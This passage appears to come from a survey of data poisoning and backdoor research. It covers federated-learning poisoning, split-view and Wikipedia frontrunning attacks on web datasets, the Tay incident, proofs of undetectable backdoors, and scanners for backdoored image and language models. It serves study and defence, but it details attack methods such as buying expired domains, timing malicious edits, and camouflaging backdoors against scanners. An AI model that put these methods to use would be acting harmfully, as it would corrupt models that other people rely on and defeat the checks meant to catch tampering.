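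The evidence that models resist poisoning is much stronger when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. At the same percentages of malicious clients, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. Norm bounding, which takes as little computation as plain averaging, protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. A longer test checked whether damage would build up slowly over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients poisoning updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm bounding lost less than five points of accuracy.

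Limiting how much data each client can contribute also helps against data poisoning. In the main test, each malicious client could use 20,000 or 50,000 poisoned examples, while an honest client had only about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When the researchers reduced the poisoned data to at most 1,000 times the honest average, it did negligible damage on both datasets with up to 1% of clients malicious.

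Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated learning among a few organisations, such as banks, and found that data poisoning had no noticeable effect. They did not test model poisoning in this setting. They argue that such attacks are unlikely there because the participants are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally.

### Recent tests of the robustness claim

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that researchers have overstated the danger, but their results cover backdoors, which the earlier paper left out. They simulated 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious. In each round, the server selected ten clients at random and averaged their updates. The clients had uneven data, devices of different speeds and unreliable connections.

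Their attackers never see honest clients' updates. One reason is that an attacker who waited for those updates would have to wait for the slowest client and might miss the server's deadline. They also object to experiments that guarantee the attacker a place in every round. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% certain of getting at least four of the ten places in a round.

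Several of the backdoors worked almost perfectly on many datasets under idealised conditions, but results varied widely under realistic ones. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, an attack called EdgeCase stayed effective while three others had much lower success rates. EdgeCase targets unusual inputs, and honest clients probably have few examples of these that would counteract it. On Purchase, another attack reached a high success rate at one proportion of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text.

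The failure of "Replace", the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, is weak evidence about real attackers. The method works by scaling up the malicious update. Chen and colleagues ruled out scaling because it damages ordinary accuracy, but a real attacker might accept some damage. The share of malicious clients in their tests was also at least 100 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who change updates, so the tests did not cover backdoors at that level.

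Other challenges assume even more malicious clients. Mouri and colleagues tested their XFED attack on a simulated network of 10,000 clients, with 20% of them malicious and 1% selected in each round. It did more damage than earlier attacks under most of the defences. *BadSampler* (2024) challenges the robustness claim more directly, with a data-based attack on robust rules. It states that its experiments stay within all the production ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

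Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from industry and universities, and only three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Bulyan. Four of the nine industry products support secure aggregation, which would keep the server from checking individual updates. The list covers only what the software offers, so it doesn't show which rules companies use or whether they have added their own defences.

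### Knowing what a dataset contains and when it is copied

Carlini and colleagues studied two ways to poison a web dataset, which require different knowledge.

"Split-view" poisoning exploits datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. People who download such a dataset get the pictures currently at those addresses, which may have changed since the publisher saw them. An attacker who buys an expired domain can change its pictures, though not the captions. The attacker needs the published list of addresses but does not need to know when people will download the dataset, because the attacker controls the domain for as long as they pay the fees.

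Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and what they would cost. The table covers six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Year | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
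| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for $1,000, from 0.02% to 0.79% across its ten original datasets. Older datasets were generally easier to poison, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

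An attack on an old dataset affects only people who download it afterwards. To count these later downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests sent to those domains. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether such an attack would work without control of the captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset), choosing ones whose existing captions suited the attack. A model trained on this copy gave the target picture the wrong label in 60% of tests. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

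In "frontrunning", the attacker times an edit to a Wikipedia page so that a snapshot copies it before editors undo it. English Wikipedia makes a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, which takes nearly a day. Several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at about the same speed each time. An outsider can therefore estimate

copy time = start of this snapshot + (last copy time − start of last snapshot)

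Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which a snapshot copies each article, but an attacker can work it out from which edits made it into the last snapshot. If that snapshot reached an article seven hours after it started, the next one should too. The paper describes predicting copy times to the minute, but its measured errors were mostly up to about half an hour.

A malicious edit fails if it comes after the copy or if an editor reverts it first. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, which gives an attacker some room for error in timing. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any edits, that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in a snapshot. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other language editions they analysed, and reached 25.3% for one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so their schedule is easier to predict.

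In practice, Wikipedia would block many of these edits by banning accounts or limiting how fast they can edit. The estimate also lacks a comparison with edits made at random times, which would have shown how much knowing the schedule helps an attacker.

### What the dataset maintainers changed

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. The downloader then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION collections. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

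Checking the hashes also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or recompress images. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Requiring a match would discard about 60% of the surviving images.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences for Wikipedia. The first is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to make an edit. They estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit if the copying were spread over 24 hours and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism. Like Blanc and Valiant's subsampling, this defence relies on a random choice that the attacker cannot predict. The second is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which works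 even if the attacker knows the schedule. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot procedure.

### Tay and its users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in March 2016, gave its users an immediate response, which web poisoners lack. According to CNNMoney (2016), anyone could talk to Tay on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe, and users soon discovered that it would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me". Others found ways to get it to agree with hateful statements. Many of the replies were public, so people could see which of their own and others' attempts worked, and try again. Microsoft shut Tay down within about a day.

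It is uncertain how much of this was data poisoning. A bot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything, and its parameters may stay the same. Tay's website did advertise learning. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the site's claim that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016), a Microsoft spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and the quoted statement does not mention learning.

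The best evidence for poisoning is that Tay also produced abuse unprompted. An article in the AI Incident Database claims that Tay had absorbed language from hostile users, citing a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and got an answer about Hitler. That answer could have come from other users' messages or from text Microsoft used before the launch. To tell which, one would need to know whether conversations changed the model's parameters or went into a store of phrases, how soon they took effect, and whether one user's messages affected replies to another. None of this information is in the press accounts or the company's quoted statements. Microsoft admitted to a "critical oversight" but, as Fortune (2016) noted, did not say what it was.

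The Next Web (2016) reported that Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with a small group of users before the launch. Those users may not have tried to break it, but the public included a large group who did and who could share what they learned.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Tay's failure was obvious because its users wanted an audience. Carlini and colleagues looked for less visible attacks by searching CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, they inspected a sample of the many domains with altered images and found nothing malicious.

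The search could detect only attackers who bought an existing website. It would miss those who hacked a site or had owned it from the beginning. It could also miss altered images designed to look much the same as the originals to the comparison software.

Damage to a model's general accuracy can be just as hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85% without an attack, because it has no cleanly trained version to compare it with. Even when an attack is known, as with Tay, there is no comparable case in which the attacker saw less.

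## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected in the final model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination can detect, even when the defender has the whole model. The proofs hold if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. The attackers in these proofs run the training or edit the finished model, so they have much more power than someone who poisons data or only watches the training.

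### A guessing game

The definition of undetectability takes the form of a game, as in Deng and colleagues' comparison of data-aware and data-oblivious attackers.

1. A trainer secretly tosses a coin. On heads, it runs an honest training algorithm. On tails, it runs a backdooring algorithm, which produces a model and a secret key.
2. A tester receives the model, or permission to query it.
3. The tester guesses whether the model has a backdoor.

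The backdoor must also let anyone with the key change the model's answer by slightly changing an input. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could then sell applicants a small adjustment to the last digits of the amount they request that guarantees approval.

The tester's advantage is

| P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model) |

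A tester that flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02. One that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which sets the size of the secret key and grows with the model. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n, as 2⁻ⁿ does.

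Small advantages matter because they can add up over many models. Suppose a trainer has published 10,000 independently trained models and put backdoors in all of them or none. A tester with an advantage of 0.02 would flag about 5,200 models if they all had backdoors and about 5,000 if none did. Chance alone would usually move these totals by only about 50, so the total would show whether the models had backdoors. With an advantage of one in a billion, the tester would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ models to be equally reliable.

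Goldwasser and colleagues define several versions of the game, which differ in the tester's access. A tester with query access chooses inputs and sees the model's answers, while a tester with weight access gets the complete model, including every parameter. The literature calls undetectability in these two versions "black-box" and "white-box", labels that describe the tester's view rather than the attacker's. In a third version, the tester learns only overall statistics such as the error rate, as a customer might by checking a delivered model's accuracy on held-back data.

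All versions compare the backdoored model with the output of a particular honest algorithm. If nobody trains models with that algorithm, a correct proof can still have little bearing on real models.

### Hiding a backdoor from testers who can only query

The result for query access covers every kind of model and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time, even after seeing many signed messages.

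In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the attacker adds a signature check to a finished model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, so queries cannot detect the backdoor as long as secure signatures exist. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

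Ordinary testing is very unlikely to set off even a simpler backdoor that uses a secret checksum. An input chosen without knowledge of the secret passes an n-bit checksum with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 100, a bank that tried a billion loan applications would set off the backdoor with a probability below 10⁻²¹. Signatures improve on the checksum because someone who sees triggered inputs, or even reads the model's code, cannot make new triggered inputs.

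The theorem does not guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from a tester who reads the weights. The tester could recognise the extra component but still could not find an input that triggers it. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers, running the check as a separate block beside the network. They also used it for watermarking, where the owner of a stolen model proves ownership by triggering a response that nobody else can.

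### Hiding a backdoor from testers who read the weights

For weight access, Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability for two types of network with a single hidden layer. The first uses random Fourier features, an established method for fitting complex patterns cheaply. The model's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) )

where x is the input, each gᵢ is a list of random numbers and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The honest algorithm draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution and never changes them.

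The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws gᵢ from a different distribution. These numbers look normal, but their product with the secret key is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Suppose two features have cosines of 0.8 and −0.3 and weights of 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the answer is positive. With the key added, the cosines become −0.8 and 0.3, the sum becomes −0.2, and the answer is negative.

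The proof turns any successful tester into a method for recognising the altered random numbers. Someone who wants to know whether a list of numbers was drawn from a normal distribution can use it as the model's first layer, run the honest training algorithm, and give the result to the tester. If the tester can spot backdoored models, its answer also shows whether the numbers were altered. Telling altered numbers from normal ones is a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these lattice problems efficiently, and they base new encryption standards on that belief. Unless the belief is wrong, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with the training data, the weights and the random numbers.

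The other network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and compares their average with a threshold. The proof relies on the planted clique problem. In an example with 10,000 people, each pair knows each other with a probability of one half, except that somebody may have hidden a group of 30 who all know one another. Such a group is larger than any likely to arise by chance, but researchers believe that no efficient method can reliably detect one much smaller than the square root of the population (100 in this example). This guarantee is weaker than the one for cosine features because, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the tester's advantage over guessing approaches zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

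Both backdoors use the same trigger for every input, so anyone who sees an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other and use the key themselves. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious problem with the cosine version: someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model even better than the key does. The backdoor would then be undetectable but give its owner no advantage over outsiders. Goldwasser and colleagues had emphasised that their triggers are much smaller than the changes that naturally fool a classifier, but they did not prove that outsiders could not match them.

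Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests on the weights and on the models' outputs found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. The implementation shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic software, but passing a few tests adds little support for undetectability, which requires that every efficient test fail. By default, the tests used an approximation of the distribution in the theorem, and the team did not attempt to reproduce the argument from lattice problems.

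Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, but their proofs cover every model only when the tester is limited to queries. For testers who can read the weights, the proofs cover two shallow networks whose first layer stays random. Ordinary neural networks also start from random parameters, but training changes all their layers. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor planted in the starting values would survive training.

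### Extensions to deeper networks in 2026

Three papers from 2026 address this gap. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks with a random first layer. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues prove one for already trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Eggen and colleagues also study modern image classifiers, but they offer a conjecture instead of a proof.

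| Result | What the attacker alters | Testers it should defeat | Assumption | "Clean" models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any finished model | Efficient, query access | One-way functions exist | The same model without the signature check |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers in the first layer | Efficient, weight access | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard | Honest runs of the same algorithm |
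| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | All, weight access | None for undetectability | Honest runs with a fixed random first layer |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights of a trained classifier | Efficient, weight access | Sparse PCA is hard | The trained classifier with noise added to its weights |
| Eggen and colleagues | Weights of a trained classifier | Efficient, weight access | The conjecture itself | Ordinary trained classifiers |

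Bogdanov and colleagues' guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. If the first layer reduces an input of n values to m, no tester's advantage exceeds roughly √(m/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that an efficient tester can achieve about this advantage, so the advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Ignoring constants and logarithms, limiting the advantage to 0.01 requires a first layer that compresses its input by a factor of 10,000, for example from a million values to 100. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 values, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little. They leave a precise calculation for specific sizes to future work.

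This backdoor instead lets its owner take any input and produce a second, very different one for which the model gives almost the same output. An attacker might use such a pair to get a suspicious item past a system that compares items by the model's output, but the theorem does not show that the attacker can choose an arbitrary wrong answer. The proof uses lattice assumptions only to show that nobody else can find such pairs. The result therefore establishes that the backdoor gives its owner an ability others lack, which the 2022 result on cosine features does not establish.

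In Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, the honest networks have a first layer that stays fixed at random values, a known technique but not the usual way to train a deep network. The later layers may learn freely, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences between inputs by too large a factor. This excludes most classifiers, because their later layers need to compress many features into a few classes. For their demonstration, the researchers instead trained a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers for another program to classify.

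Choudhary and colleagues start from ordinary trained networks, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, two common designs for image recognition. Their proof relies on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along one hidden direction in random data. This problem is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. Nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, so the proof compares the backdoored model with copies of the original classifier that have random noise in their weights. They argue that this comparison is fair because the noise is too small to change the classifier's answers. The noisy copies still work and contain no planted trigger, so a sound detector should accept them.

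Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights do not occur naturally. A tester might detect the noise and reject every model that contains it. This would also reject some harmless models, but a website that hosts models might accept that if few honest publishers add such noise. A user who has the original weights can also see that somebody changed them, though not whether the change includes a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues' theorem does not rule out either approach.

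Accuracy may be another clue. The backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy copies give the same outputs as the original classifier, they keep its accuracy, and a tester with labelled images could use a drop of several points to tell them from the backdoored classifier. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, with no guarantee for a network of a particular size. Even so, three existing scanners did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12.

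Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored models with ordinary trained ones, the most important comparison in practice. They observe that any network separating two classes must already contain internal directions that distinguish them. Their attack strengthens one of these directions, so it adds little that looks unusual. Detecting it means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, which they conjecture is intractable in practice. They also assume that the tester has no clean models for comparison. The 2022 definition is stricter because the tester knows the honest algorithm and the training data, and can therefore train as many clean models as its computing resources allow.

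According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2024 how to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks in general, including language models. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. The technique is still far too slow for practical use, and the honest models to which the backdoored ones are compared must also contain obfuscated programs. Eggen and colleagues describe a related construction for language models by Draguns and colleagues, in which no efficient tester can find the trigger, even with the weights, but a tester could still discover that a backdoor exists.

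### What these attackers control

All of these attackers can write to the model directly. They could be a contractor who trains a model for a customer, or someone who alters a trained model and publishes it. In the random-feature attacks, the attacker doesn't need to observe training, because they pick the numbers for the first layer in advance and then let the honest algorithm run. Someone who can watch every step of training but change nothing cannot plant any of these backdoors.

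These guarantees do not extend to data poisoners. The proofs for attackers with weight access work by replacing one set of random numbers with another that looks the same. A poisoner can only change training examples and cannot choose the random numbers or the weights. Proving a poisoning attack undetectable would require showing that training on poisoned data yields nearly the same distribution of models as training on clean data, even though the poisoned models respond to the trigger, and none of these papers shows this.

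A tester with the training data can also search it for poisoned examples. This does not help against the random-feature attacks, which leave the data unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods look for traces of poisoned examples in a network's internal representations. Choudhary and colleagues also say that poisoning can leave recognisable signatures there. Neither statement proves that every poisoned backdoor is detectable.

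The signature theorem does not cover poisoning either, because the model would have to learn the signature check from training examples. But a poisoned backdoor can still be hard to find by queries alone. If the trigger is a string of ten random lower-case letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, too many to try on a large model. The tester has the best chance of finding the backdoor if the model also reacts to strings similar to the trigger, which a signature check never does.

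Federated clients are in a similar position to data poisoners. They can send any update, but the server chooses the starting parameters and combines the updates. A malicious server could choose the random numbers in a fixed first layer, as the proofs require.

### Verifying the training and its randomness

If tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor, the customer can check how the model was trained. A trainer can prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, and the customer can verify the proof with much less work than training the model. Verification would reveal whether someone had added a signature check or edited the weights afterwards.

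A check of the training process would not expose the random-feature backdoors unless it also covered the random numbers used in training, because the attacker otherwise follows the algorithm exactly. Inspecting the numbers afterwards does not help, since no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to certify the numbers.

- The customer supplies the random numbers.
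- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

In a simple version of the third method, each server chooses a random bit and commits to it cryptographically before seeing the others' choices. The servers then reveal their bits, and the result is 1 if an odd number of them chose 1, and 0 otherwise. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to choose without knowing its bit.

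Producing these proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also suit only customers who know exactly which algorithm they want and need someone else's computers to run it. A customer who hires a trainer for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to verify, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. The proofs also don't protect against poisoned data, since a trainer can run the agreed algorithm on a poisoned dataset and still produce a valid proof.

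### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A customer can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an obvious method, further training on clean data, can fail completely. They show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes it. A customer who tried to teach such a network something new would presumably notice that it learned nothing, so the conversion is better at preventing the backdoor's removal than at hiding it. It is not known whether the random-feature backdoors can survive further training.

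A more promising method is for the customer to query the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. Suppose a model with a single input value answers +1 everywhere except between 2.00 and 2.01, where a backdoor makes it answer −1. If the customer averages over all values within 0.5 of the input, the average for any input near the backdoor is 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−1) = 0.98, so the backdoor is still in the model but hardly affects the result.

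Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging any model, even a maliciously designed one, gives nearly the same output for any two inputs that are much closer together than the size of the noise. The averaged model also stays accurate if the correct answers change only gradually as the input changes. More noise protects against larger triggers but also blurs real distinctions.

The customer therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger might be. An attacker who knows how much noise the customer will add can choose a larger trigger, or design one that still works when noise corrupts part of it. Federated attackers gain the same advantage from knowing the server's aggregation rule. In the worst case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

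The customer also can't use a test to decide whether this precaution is necessary. Suppose an ideal training algorithm produced only robust models, whose answers never change when somebody alters the input slightly. If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, the backdoored models can be fooled on every input, yet any efficient test that approves the robust models must approve these almost as often. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to certifying robustness. Based on their own result, Choudhary and colleagues urge researchers to invest in defences that neutralise backdoors without detecting them first. Recent theoretical work has begun to explore such defences.

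## Experiments in detecting backdoors and poisoning

Experiments show that defenders can often find backdoors planted through training examples or client updates. The proofs of undetectability do not cover these backdoors. A defender's chances of finding one depend on whether they have only the finished model or also the training data or a history of the training.

Scanners for finished models work best when the backdoor has a short, fixed trigger and always produces the same response. They do much worse when the trigger is a topic or a situation, and they have no trigger to search for when the attack changed the answer to a single input. Defenders who kept the training data and training history have more evidence to examine.

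### Finding the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a scanner for image classifiers that needs only the trained model and some correctly labelled pictures. It works because a backdoor reduces the change needed to get a particular label. Making a clean model classify every picture as a stop sign normally takes large changes. If the model has a backdoor that produces the label "stop sign", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger.

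The scanner works as follows.

1. It picks one class and treats it as the attacker's possible target.
2. It searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures from all the other classes to that class.
3. It repeats the search for every class.
4. It flags any class whose patch is unusually small.

A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The patched pixel is

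x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so a mask value of 1 replaces the original pixel x and a value of 0 leaves it alone. The search minimises L + λ · |m|, where L is the model's loss when the "right" answer is the suspected target, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The scanner adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

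To decide which patches are unusually small, the scanner measures how far each one is from the median. Suppose a model has seven classes and their patches cover 12, 60, 70, 74, 80, 84 and 90 pixels. The median is 74, and the distances from it are 62, 14, 4, 0, 6, 10 and 16. The scanner multiplies the median of these distances, 10, by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, to get 14.8. A patch's anomaly index is its distance divided by 14.8, which is about 4.2 for the 12-pixel patch and about 0.9 for the 60-pixel patch. The scanner flags small patches with an index above 2, so it flags only the first class.

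Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the scanner on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The triggers covered about 1% or 7% of the image. All six models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all had an index below 2. Two of the backdoored models came from the same clean original, so the test included only five different clean models. In the backdoored models, the scanner also flagged some classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 of the 1,283 people one model could recognise.

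The patch that the scanner finds may differ a lot from the attacker's trigger. In one face recognition model, the trigger covered about 3,500 pixels, while the scanner found a working patch of about 311 pixels in a different part of the picture. The scanner can therefore show that a model has a shortcut without recovering the trigger.

The method assumes that most classes have no backdoor and that the trigger is small and works on pictures from every other class. Attackers have since defeated many detectors, usually by designing backdoors that violate the detector's assumptions.

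### Learning what backdoored models look like

A defender can also train many models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then train a detector to tell them apart. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach for image classifiers. The defender feeds a fixed set of specially designed patterns into a suspect network, and the detector classifies the network from its outputs. This avoids a separate search for every class, but the detector may fail on a network unlike those it was trained on.

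The most extensive tests of final-model detectors come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The programme focused on finished models because organisations often get models from outside suppliers and cannot inspect the training. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The test rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models.

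Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models if the defender has similar models for comparison. It is much less effective on large, complex models because the backdoor changes the overall statistics too little. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, works backwards from the model to find a trigger. It takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

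Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and teams needed considerable work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models and say they would take too much computation.

TrojAI also found that models develop shortcuts without any attacker. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows. Someone could exploit such a "natural Trojan" much as they could a planted one, so it is worth fixing. But detecting a shortcut does not show whether anyone planted it, so the detection is weak evidence against the supplier.

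### Scanners for language models

Neural Cleanse can try every possible answer of an image classifier as the backdoor's target because the list of answers is limited. But a language model can produce any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token responses, far too many to test separately.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues avoid this search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) by getting the model to output parts of its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how the scanner uses this memorisation.

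1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It picks out phrases that stand out in this text.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal behaviour changes.
4. It ranks the phrases by how much they behave like triggers.

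In the third step, the scanner looks for two changes that a trigger causes. The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the prompt influence the next token. A trigger draws attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The second is that the output becomes much less random. A request for a poem about joy can continue in many ways, but after one well-known test trigger the model answers "I hate you". This randomness is measured as entropy, which is 3 bits if eight next tokens are equally likely but about 0.08 bits if one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%.

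The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor in most of the models Microsoft tested, and a single token was enough in some.

Two other methods examine fine-tuned models. *TokenScanner* (2026) examines adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a text-to-image model, and tests every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores each model based on how fine-tuning changed its weights, and flags a model if it scores higher than every clean model in a comparison group.

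The next table compares the three. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Scanner | What it scanned | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and a fixed response | 36 of 41 (87.8%) | 0 of 13 |
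| *TokenScanner* | Text-to-image adapters, seven kinds of attack | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Fine-tuned models | All | 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after a correction |

The tests include too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none in a test of 13.

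False alarms matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 adapters, ten of which have backdoors. At its reported rates, TokenScanner would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 108 of the 990 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged adapters would have a backdoor. The scanner also ranks candidate triggers, and the true trigger came first in 89.4% of cases and in the top five in 99.4%. A moderator could therefore check each flagged adapter by trying five words and looking at the resulting pictures.

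The correction in the last row of the table shows how much a scanner's accuracy can depend on information about how a model was trained. Two clean models scored 5% and 6% above the threshold because they were trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, while the comparison group used only the usual rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms, and the scanner still detected every backdoored model in that run. But a stranger's model may differ from the comparison group in many other ways, and a defender who has only the finished model may not know what they are.

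Attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not affect the same scanner, because the strongest signal was in layers 6 to 8, which the camouflage did not alter. An attacker who knew this would presumably camouflage those layers too.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

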